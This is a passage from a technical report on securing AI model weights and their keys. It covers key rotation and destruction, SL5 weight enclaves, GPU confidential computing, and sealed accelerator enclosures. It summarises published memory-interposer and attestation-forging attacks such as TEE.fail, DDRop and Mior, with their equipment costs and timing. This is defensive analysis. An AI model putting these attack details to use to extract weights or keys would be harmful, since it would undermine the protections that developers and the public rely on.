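A measurement shows which program is running but not whether that program is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of an approved application that can export data, and can still do so after attestation. Somebody has to review the code for ways it could leak weights or keys.

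The broker also can't detect a report forged with a stolen chip-identity key. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE refers to the research on such thefts but doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The broker can refuse a compromised processor only after its owner learns of the theft and someone revokes the certificate.

The wiping rule has a similar weakness, because a program can record that it has wiped a key while a copy remains in memory. According to the article, the reference software can't prove that no copy remains. A thief who has already broken into the TEE can also ignore the rule.

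The public tests provide little evidence about real hardware. In Siddique's demonstration, the broker released a placeholder key to the approved software and refused it to an altered version, but the demonstration used synthetic attestation reports and no model weights. The 91 checks in the public test suite also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, which is better evidence that the key release works, but not that the hardware would resist a physical attack.

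### Rotating the key

Replacing a key, which engineers call rotation, shuts out only a thief who hasn't yet copied what the old key protects:

| What the developer replaces | Work involved | Thief it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Encrypting each 32-byte data key again | One who has the old root key but no copy of the encrypted data keys |
| Data key | Encrypting the whole weight file again | One who has the old data key but no copy of the encrypted weights |
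| The model | Training a new one | One who has the old weights |

If someone steals a root key, the developer should replace the data keys too, because the thief may already have decrypted them. Re-encrypting a two-terabyte file at two gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes. Finding every copy will probably take longer, and the old key can still decrypt any copy the developer misses.

Rotating keys creates physical risks, because the weights are unencrypted while the server changes their key, and staff may have to open the vault to set up the new root key. The developer can change the keys on a server that has passed attestation and require the same quorum and time delay as for creating the root key. Rotating the root key often would mean more vault visits for little benefit. It makes more sense to replace it when a custodian leaves, a module goes missing or someone finds evidence of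 tampering.

### Destroying it

Destroying a key makes every encrypted copy of the weights unreadable, including copies that the developer has lost track of. This works only if no copy of the key survives in a replica, a backup or a running server.

A developer can retire one model by encrypting the other models' data keys under a new root key and then destroying every copy of the old root key. This is safer than only deleting the retired model's encrypted data key, because an old backup tape may still hold a copy that anyone with the old root key could decrypt. If the old root key is backed up as five shares, three of which are needed to rebuild it, destroying any three is enough to destroy that backup, because the remaining two reveal nothing.

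At this stage, the physical risk comes from discarded equipment. Memory chips that held a key for years can retain an imprint of it, so the developer should shred them while two people watch and check serial numbers against a list. Guo and Tomlinson warn that accelerators can also retain data, which the next user may be able to read if the system doesn't clear the memory properly after a task.

### Enclaves, shielded rooms and two-person access

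The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has written the most detailed plan for securing the surroundings of a key to model weights. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a plan for defending against an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion.

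An AI developer would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only programs that the developer has tested and signed. Nobody can write and run code there interactively.

Hardware at the enclave's edge limits how fast data can leave. If the limit is b bytes per second, copying a weight file of size W takes at least

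W / b

seconds. At 10 kilobytes per second, two terabytes would take more than six years to leave. The same limit allows only about 1,700 words of English per second for everything the model writes to the outside, so the draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary.

A 32-byte key would get through the enclave's bandwidth limit in about three milliseconds. The limit still helps after such a leak, because the thief also needs the encrypted weights, which are inside the enclave too. But the draft requires developers to move large files between enclaves on encrypted physical media, so a thief who has the key could steal a drive in transit and get the whole model at once. The developer should therefore use a separate key for each shipment and release it to the receiving site only after the drive arrives with its seals intact.

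The rooms follow ICD 705, the US rules for protecting sensitive intelligence, including the alarm response times described earlier. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that keeps anyone from slipping in behind them, and wireless devices stay outside. At least two people with the highest of five internal clearances must be present at all times, and one of them must escort anyone without that clearance.

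Racks that process the most sensitive models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding helps most with protecting keys, because even faint signals can leak them.

Thiergart and colleagues also want two people to authorise important operations on these models or on the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must have the highest clearance. The developer can enforce the rule by splitting the key or by using software that requires both approvals. Either method would help against the hijacked administrator account described earlier, because one account could no longer get anything decrypted on its own.

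The draft requires FIPS 140-3 level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and two such devices from different suppliers on each link, so that one manufacturer's mistake doesn't expose the traffic. It sets no level for modules that store weight keys, leaving that to other frameworks and the developer's own policy. It lists as an open question whether level 3 is enough against such an attacker.

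### Recommendations, drafts and actual practice

RAND's 2024 recommendations, some of which it calls urgent priorities for frontier developers, include confidential computing as well as the module for machine learning mentioned earlier. SecurityWeek (2024) describes confidential computing as encrypting data in storage and in transit and decrypting it only inside a heavily protected environment.

NIST's SP 800-239 is also a draft, and was open for comment until 25 September 2026. Guo and Tomlinson recommend tamper-resistant hardware that protects keys and checks software before it runs, confidential computing, and final human approval for critical actions such as putting a new model into service. Human approval fits well with attestation, because people can approve the list of permitted programs while machines handle each key release. The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves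 the site perimeter, the building and the staff to a separate project, and sets no rules for security modules or key custodians.

From 1 January 2027, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*).

None of these documents shows how a particular developer stores its own weight keys. The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic gives design principles and doesn't describe Anthropic's own system. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but according to the acknowledgments, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it, and their involvement doesn't show that either company follows it.

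Commercial use of confidential computing is easier to find, though it is often meant to protect customers' data. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian developer Cohere said in September 2026 it was using the technique so that neither it nor its cloud providers could see what customers send to its models. Siddique told Pogorelec that WCM instead "protects the model from the customer". Cohere plans to publish the software that serves its models so that auditors can confirm the software doesn't log or export data. The same kind of audit would help protect weight keys, because attestation can prove that a server is running the audited program.

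### Is it worth building for the strongest attackers?

Thiergart and colleagues argue that developers have to start years before a serious threat appears, because secure buildings take a long time to construct and chip makers have to include security features before they finalise a design. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 protection within six months of deciding to.

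Lost convenience and revenue are major drawbacks. The protected network has no outside connections, but RAND assumes that most commercial uses need a model to be available online. The SL5 draft is mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and would get much of a model's value from using it internally. A developer that also sells access would need a second system for the models it sells, with weaker protection for the keys there.

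Sceptics, including some of the experts RAND interviewed, doubt that a private company could stop a determined state even with all of these measures. The draft partly supports this view. Companies can check staff only through sources that private employers may lawfully use, and the draft says they may need the government's help. A developer's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the draft leaves open whether such a certificate provides meaningful assurance.

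Requiring two people to access the keys makes weak vetting less dangerous. Suppose 20 employees have the highest clearance and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is corrupt is 18%, but the chance that at least two are is only 1.7%. These odds don't hold against a state, which doesn't recruit at random. Once it has recruited one employee, that person can tell it which colleagues have debts or relatives abroad.

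This doubt is a poor reason to postpone a good module, a quorum, a time delay or an audited release program. These measures cost little compared with training a model, and they work against criminals and single insiders whether or not they would stop a state. The doubt is a stronger reason to delay shielded racks and purpose-built rooms, which are mainly meant to defeat intelligence services, because two recruited custodians could bypass both. A developer could start now on the slow steps, such as designing the building and negotiating with the government over background checks, and hold off on the expensive equipment until it knows whether adequate checks are possible. The draft gives a figure for the attacker's budget but not for the cost of the defences, so developers will have to work out that cost before they can judge whether the full plan is worth it.

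## Can AI accelerators be given the same physical protection?

Once a server has used a released data key to load a model, the decrypted weights are in the memory of its AI accelerators, which are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). An attacker who can read that memory can get the weights without the key.

A large model also has to be spread over several chips. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (2026), so a two-terabyte weight file needs at least seven. The weights cross several links to reach the GPUs, and intermediate results keep crossing the links between GPUs while the model runs. Nvidia sells these GPUs in a rack of 72, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which is in full production, according to its product page.

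### What current accelerators encrypt

Nvidia's GPUs have offered a TEE since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It works only together with a TEE in the server's main processor (CPU). Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how data reaches the GPU:

1. The CPU runs the owner's software in a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off part of the server whose memory the CPU encrypts.
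2. That software and the GPU agree on a session key. The GPU proves its identity and firmware with an attestation report.
3. The software encrypts the data with the session key and puts it in an unprotected area of memory. The GPU fetches it, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it.

The sender combines the session key with a counter that changes with every message, so the same data looks different each time it is sent. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, the GPU rejects it because the counters don't match.

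Once the data reaches the GPU, it has to be in plaintext in the GPU's own memory, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). That memory sits in the same package as the processor, so it has no socket or exposed wires to tap.

Each generation has encrypted more of the links:

| Generation | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Not encrypted |
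| Blackwell | Encrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs | Sources disagree |
| Vera Rubin | Encrypted | Encrypted across the rack of 72 | – |

Papers disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 does, but the study had no B100 to test. *CloakLM* (2026) states that Hopper and Blackwell only restrict which programs can read the memory and leave the weights in plaintext, because encrypting every access would slow the chip too much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected in GPU memory, which could mean either encryption or access control. A developer should assume plaintext until Nvidia specifies otherwise.

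Nvidia aims to stop "basic physical attacks", such as using an interposer, a small device inserted into a connection to read or change the data passing through. It does not aim to stop sophisticated attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the package to probe the memory inside, which is difficult and likely to ruin the chip. They also found the system hard to check from outside, because Nvidia publishes few details and keeps most of the firmware closed.

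Nvidia aims to protect against interposers on both the server's main memory and the link to the GPU. But the CPU encrypts main memory, and Intel and AMD don't promise that their CPUs will withstand interposers.

### Attacks on the server's memory

Main memory comes on removable sticks, and an interposer fits between a stick and its socket. The 2025 attacks exploited the way server CPUs encrypt this memory. If K is the encryption key, a the address and x the data, what travels to the memory stick is

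C = E<sub>K</sub>(a, x)

The encryption uses no changing counter, so writing the same data to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the connection can't read the data directly but can see when it repeats. If a program's memory accesses depend on a secret key, the pattern of repeats can reveal that key.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a major root cause of two of the attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Intel's older TEE for personal computers avoided the repetition. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up that protection to increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

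The table compares the 2025 attacks with two from September 2026.

| Attack | Access | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Brief access to a server with DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Read and changed protected data on Intel; bypassed an earlier fix on AMD |
| WireTap, 2025 | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Up to about $1,000 | Exposed Intel attestation keys |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Interposer on newer DDR5 memory and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a protected program on AMD |
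| DDRop, 2026 | Interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the server | Low-cost circuit board | Forged Intel reports; interfered with protected machines on AMD |
| Mior, 2026 | Control of the server's software only | None | Read and changed protected data on AMD; forged its reports |

The figures for Battering RAM come from The Hacker News (2025) and from KU Leuven, where some of its discoverers work. Keysight (2025) estimates that the equipment for Battering RAM and WireTap costs between $50 and $1,000. Earlier research had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

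TEE.fail could be carried out during a maintenance visit. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) estimates that the attack takes three minutes, and the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates about 15.

TEE.fail undermined Nvidia's protection without breaking the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report and paired it with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. Breaking the CPU's TEE can also expose the weights directly, because they pass through the confidential virtual machine before reaching the GPU.

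### How the chip makers replied

Intel (2025) said that Battering RAM and WireTap were outside the protection it had promised, and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. It also said that an optional integrity check on its newer server processors gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel (2025) kept the same position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announced no fix, because AMD doesn't count physical attacks among the threats its TEE should stop.

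Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change the memory encryption of existing chips, so a real fix requires new processors.

Encryption that never repeats would not be enough either. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made a server's writes to memory disappear, so that the CPU later read old data. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the CPU cannot tell that it is out of date. On Intel's TEE, they used this to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forge its reports. Their interposer runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an owner might notice. The attacker also needs control of the server, as The Hacker News points out in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

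The Vera Rubin rack uses Nvidia's own CPU instead of Intel's or AMD's, so these results don't automatically apply to it. But its main memory is also removable, so researchers will probably test it for the same weakness.

### Checking where the chip is

*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected against interposers, because someone has to install the interposer by hand. But an attestation report doesn't show whether a chip is in a guarded room or in a thief's workshop.

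One remedy is for the developer to list the identity of every CPU and GPU it has installed behind its own guards, and have its key service refuse all other chips. A key stolen from a chip bought second-hand is then useless. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain service operators are already introducing such lists, or checks that a machine is in a known cloud data centre. The list fails if someone extracts the key of a listed chip, so the developer should take any chip off the list when it leaves the building, even for repair.

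The key service must also verify that it is connected to the chip that signed the report. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to a network connection. None of them stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

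The attack in *Mior* (2026) needs no physical access, so guards and lists do little against it. An attacker who has taken over the server's software redirects some of the security processor's memory traffic to a device they control. The processor's start-up checks then pass even though important protections are missing. A developer therefore needs AMD's fixes for such flaws as well as physical security.

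### Proposals for sealed accelerators

The most detailed plan for enclosing AI chips comes from research on checking how the chips' owners use them. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose adding two parts to an accelerator. A "guarantee processor" would monitor the accelerator's work and could, for example, confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed size. A secure enclosure would protect both the chip and the guarantee processor from tampering.

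*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* covers related ideas, such as chips that prove their location or stop working without a valid licence. It lists protection against tampering, possibly by states, as an open research problem.

In these plans, the attacker may be the chip's owner, who can work on the chip undisturbed for months. Such an owner is harder to defend against than a thief in a guarded data centre, so a design that stopped the owner would also protect model weights from the thief, provided that it erased them in time.

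Petrie and Aarne consider the same sensors that security modules use: a mesh, radio waves inside the case, or a key derived from the enclosure. They warn that deriving the key can take seconds, so a running chip also needs sensors that react within about a millisecond. The right response depends on the purpose:

- To reveal cheating after the fact, the enclosure only has to show marks of tampering.
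- To protect secrets, it has to erase all data and keys. Each accelerator should also send a regular "all OK" signal, so that staff can investigate any that go silent.
- To stop an owner from using the chip in forbidden ways, it has to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne suggest a surge from charged capacitors, built-in fuses that change the circuit for good, or a small charge of heat-producing material.

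Erasing an accelerator is harder than erasing a module. A module can drain a small memory chip almost at once, whereas a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes to clear. At its full memory speed of 22 terabytes per second, overwriting everything would take

288 / 22,000 ≈ 0.013 seconds

but only if the chip still has power and a working clock. Without them, as in a module, the data can linger.

If the GPU's memory were encrypted, a tamper response would only need to erase one 32-byte key. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory would take about 11% of an H100's computing power, compared with 3% for encrypting the links between GPUs. A dedicated circuit could reduce this overhead. Rubin's memory is about seven times as fast as the H100's, so Rubin would have to encrypt about seven times as much data per second, though it also computes much faster.

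The chip's identity key is another difficulty. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia burns it into fuses during manufacture, so cutting the power or clearing the memory doesn't erase it. Someone who steals an accelerator will probably lose the weights when the power goes off, but can still try to extract the identity key in a laboratory.

### Heat

Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a processor sealed in epoxy can give off only about 30 watts of heat. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, gives off up to 1,200 watts.

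A thin cover between the chip and its cooler would not work either if it were made of ordinary plastic. The temperature difference across a layer is

ΔT = P × d / (k × A)

where P is the heat flow, d the thickness, k how well the material conducts heat, and A the area. Take a plastic cover 0.2 mm thick, similar to the one Immler and colleagues built, with a typical k of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, over a chip of 16 square centimetres. Then

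ΔT = 1,200 × 0.0002 / (0.2 × 0.0016) = 750 °C

The chip would fail long before that. A cover there would have to be far thinner or be made mostly of material that conducts heat well.

Petrie and Aarne suggest instead putting the cooler inside the enclosure, which means letting air or liquid through the wall. Air could pass through a metal foam that has no straight path for a tool, and radio sensing could detect changes to the foam's shape. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no pipe leads from outside to the chip.

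For a whole rack, the flow is considerable. Seventy-two B200s produce about 86 kilowatts. If the water may warm by 10 °C, removing that heat takes

86,000 / (4,200 × 10) ≈ 2 litres per second

The alarm limits would have to change too. Nvidia supplies the Vera Rubin rack with water at 45 °C, which is already above the 35 °C operating limit of IBM's 4765.

On the other hand, the new rack's compute trays, the drawers that hold the GPUs, have no fans. A fan caused most of the false alarms in Shaygan Tabar and colleagues' radio tests, so radio sensing may work better in these trays than in an ordinary server, though nobody has published a test of this.

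### Cables

IBM runs a module's power and data through one thin cable folded into the mesh. An accelerator needs far more connections. A Rubin GPU can send about 1.8 terabytes per second to the other GPUs in its rack and about 0.2 to the network outside, and it can receive data at the same rates. VentureBeat puts the rack's total internal traffic at 260 terabytes per second, counting both directions, which is twice that of the previous generation.

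An enclosure around each chip would have to let all of this traffic through its wall, and the designer would have to encrypt it because an attacker could reach the wires outside. An enclosure around a rack only has to let the network traffic through, which is about a ninth as much. This is a good reason to enclose more than one chip together. Nvidia now encrypts the internal links anyway, so the remaining difficulty with a smaller enclosure is mechanical, with each of its many high-speed connectors leaving a gap in the mesh.

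### Repairs and false alarms

Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody can open once it is closed. The more GPUs it contains, the sooner one of them fails. If each has a yearly chance f of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all N survive the year is

P = (1 − f)<sup>N</sup>

False alarms work the other way. Fewer, larger enclosures have fewer sensors to go wrong. Suppose a developer trains one model on 100,000 GPUs and each enclosure gives one false alarm in 32 years, the best rate in the earlier table of alarm thresholds. Each alarm erases the GPUs inside and stops the training run, which restarts from an hourly checkpoint and so loses half an hour on average. With an invented f of 5%, the results are:

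| Sealed unit | GPUs inside | Chance that no GPU fails in a year | False alarms per day | Training time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 95% | 8.6 | 18% |
| Tray | 4 | 81% | 2.1 | 4.5% |
| Rack | 72 | 2.5% | 0.12 | 0.2% |

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept extra costs of 1% or 2%. Keeping the lost time to 1% would require each chip's sensor to give no more than one false alarm in about 570 years. More frequent checkpoints would relax that requirement.

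An accelerator holds only a copy of the weights and can load them again, so a false alarm is otherwise less serious for it than for a module, unless the alarm destroys the chip. If each enclosure had one false alarm every 32 years and each alarm destroyed the chips inside, the developer would lose about 3,100 GPUs a year, worth about $125 million at an assumed $40,000 each. The size of the enclosures wouldn't change this, because larger ones would mean fewer alarms but more chips lost in each. Destruction therefore makes little sense for a developer protecting its own weights, since it can instead erase the memory and remove the chip from the approved list.

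A sealed rack could carry spare GPUs instead of being opened for repairs. At the same 5% failure rate, 19 of its 72 GPUs would have to be spares for the rack to have a 95% chance of lasting four years. Petrie and Aarne add that spares are easier to use in racks like Nvidia's, where switches connect every GPU to every other, than in grids like Google's, where one chip's failure disrupts the routes between the rest.

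A sealed tray fits current practice better. Technicians can already replace a tray while the rest of the rack keeps working, and Nvidia has cut the time to assemble a tray from more than an hour and a half to about five minutes. Technicians could swap the whole tray without opening it and send it to a secure workshop. On these figures, each rack would need three or four replacements a year, and each replacement would usually remove three working GPUs along with the broken one.

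### Protecting the chip, the rack or the room

Protection built into the chip stays with it from the factory onward and forces an attacker to use laboratory tools. However, it doesn't cover the CPU's memory, where the interposer attacks took place, and it takes the longest to introduce. A sealed rack encloses that memory too, but it has a large surface to monitor, and one successful break-in gives access to 72 GPUs.

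A guarded room needs no new hardware and lets technicians make repairs, but it doesn't stop tampering by people allowed inside. An interposer takes minutes to install, so the two-person rule in the SL5 draft matters as much for servers as for modules, provided the second person knows what a server should look like inside.

A developer that runs its own data centre can sensibly start by securing the room, encrypting the links, putting numbered seals on the trays and keeping a list of approved chips. These measures make an interposer hard to install and a stolen identity key hard to use. They don't help a developer whose model runs on a customer's premises, because the customer controls the room. There, only a sealed chip, tray or rack would keep the weights from an operator who physically attacks the hardware.

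### What exists so far

Encrypted links and attestation are commercial products, but the enclosures are not. The one working prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power use, and they leave the enclosure to future work. The radio-sensing experiments described earlier used ordinary computers, which have much lower heat output and data rates than an AI rack. None of these projects put a tamper-responding enclosure around a working AI accelerator.

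Chip makers have begun to add some protection to the silicon. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported in November 2026 that AMD was building in a defence against attacks through the back of the chip. The defence appears to be for Versal, a family of programmable chips, rather than for AMD's AI accelerators.

Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimated that accelerators with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development after a manufacturer started work. Even if a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, the older accelerators would not be displaced before the end of 2028. They thought a small team could adapt seals, locks and cameras to existing data centres in one to three years. These would show that someone had opened a tray but would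 not erase the weights inside it.
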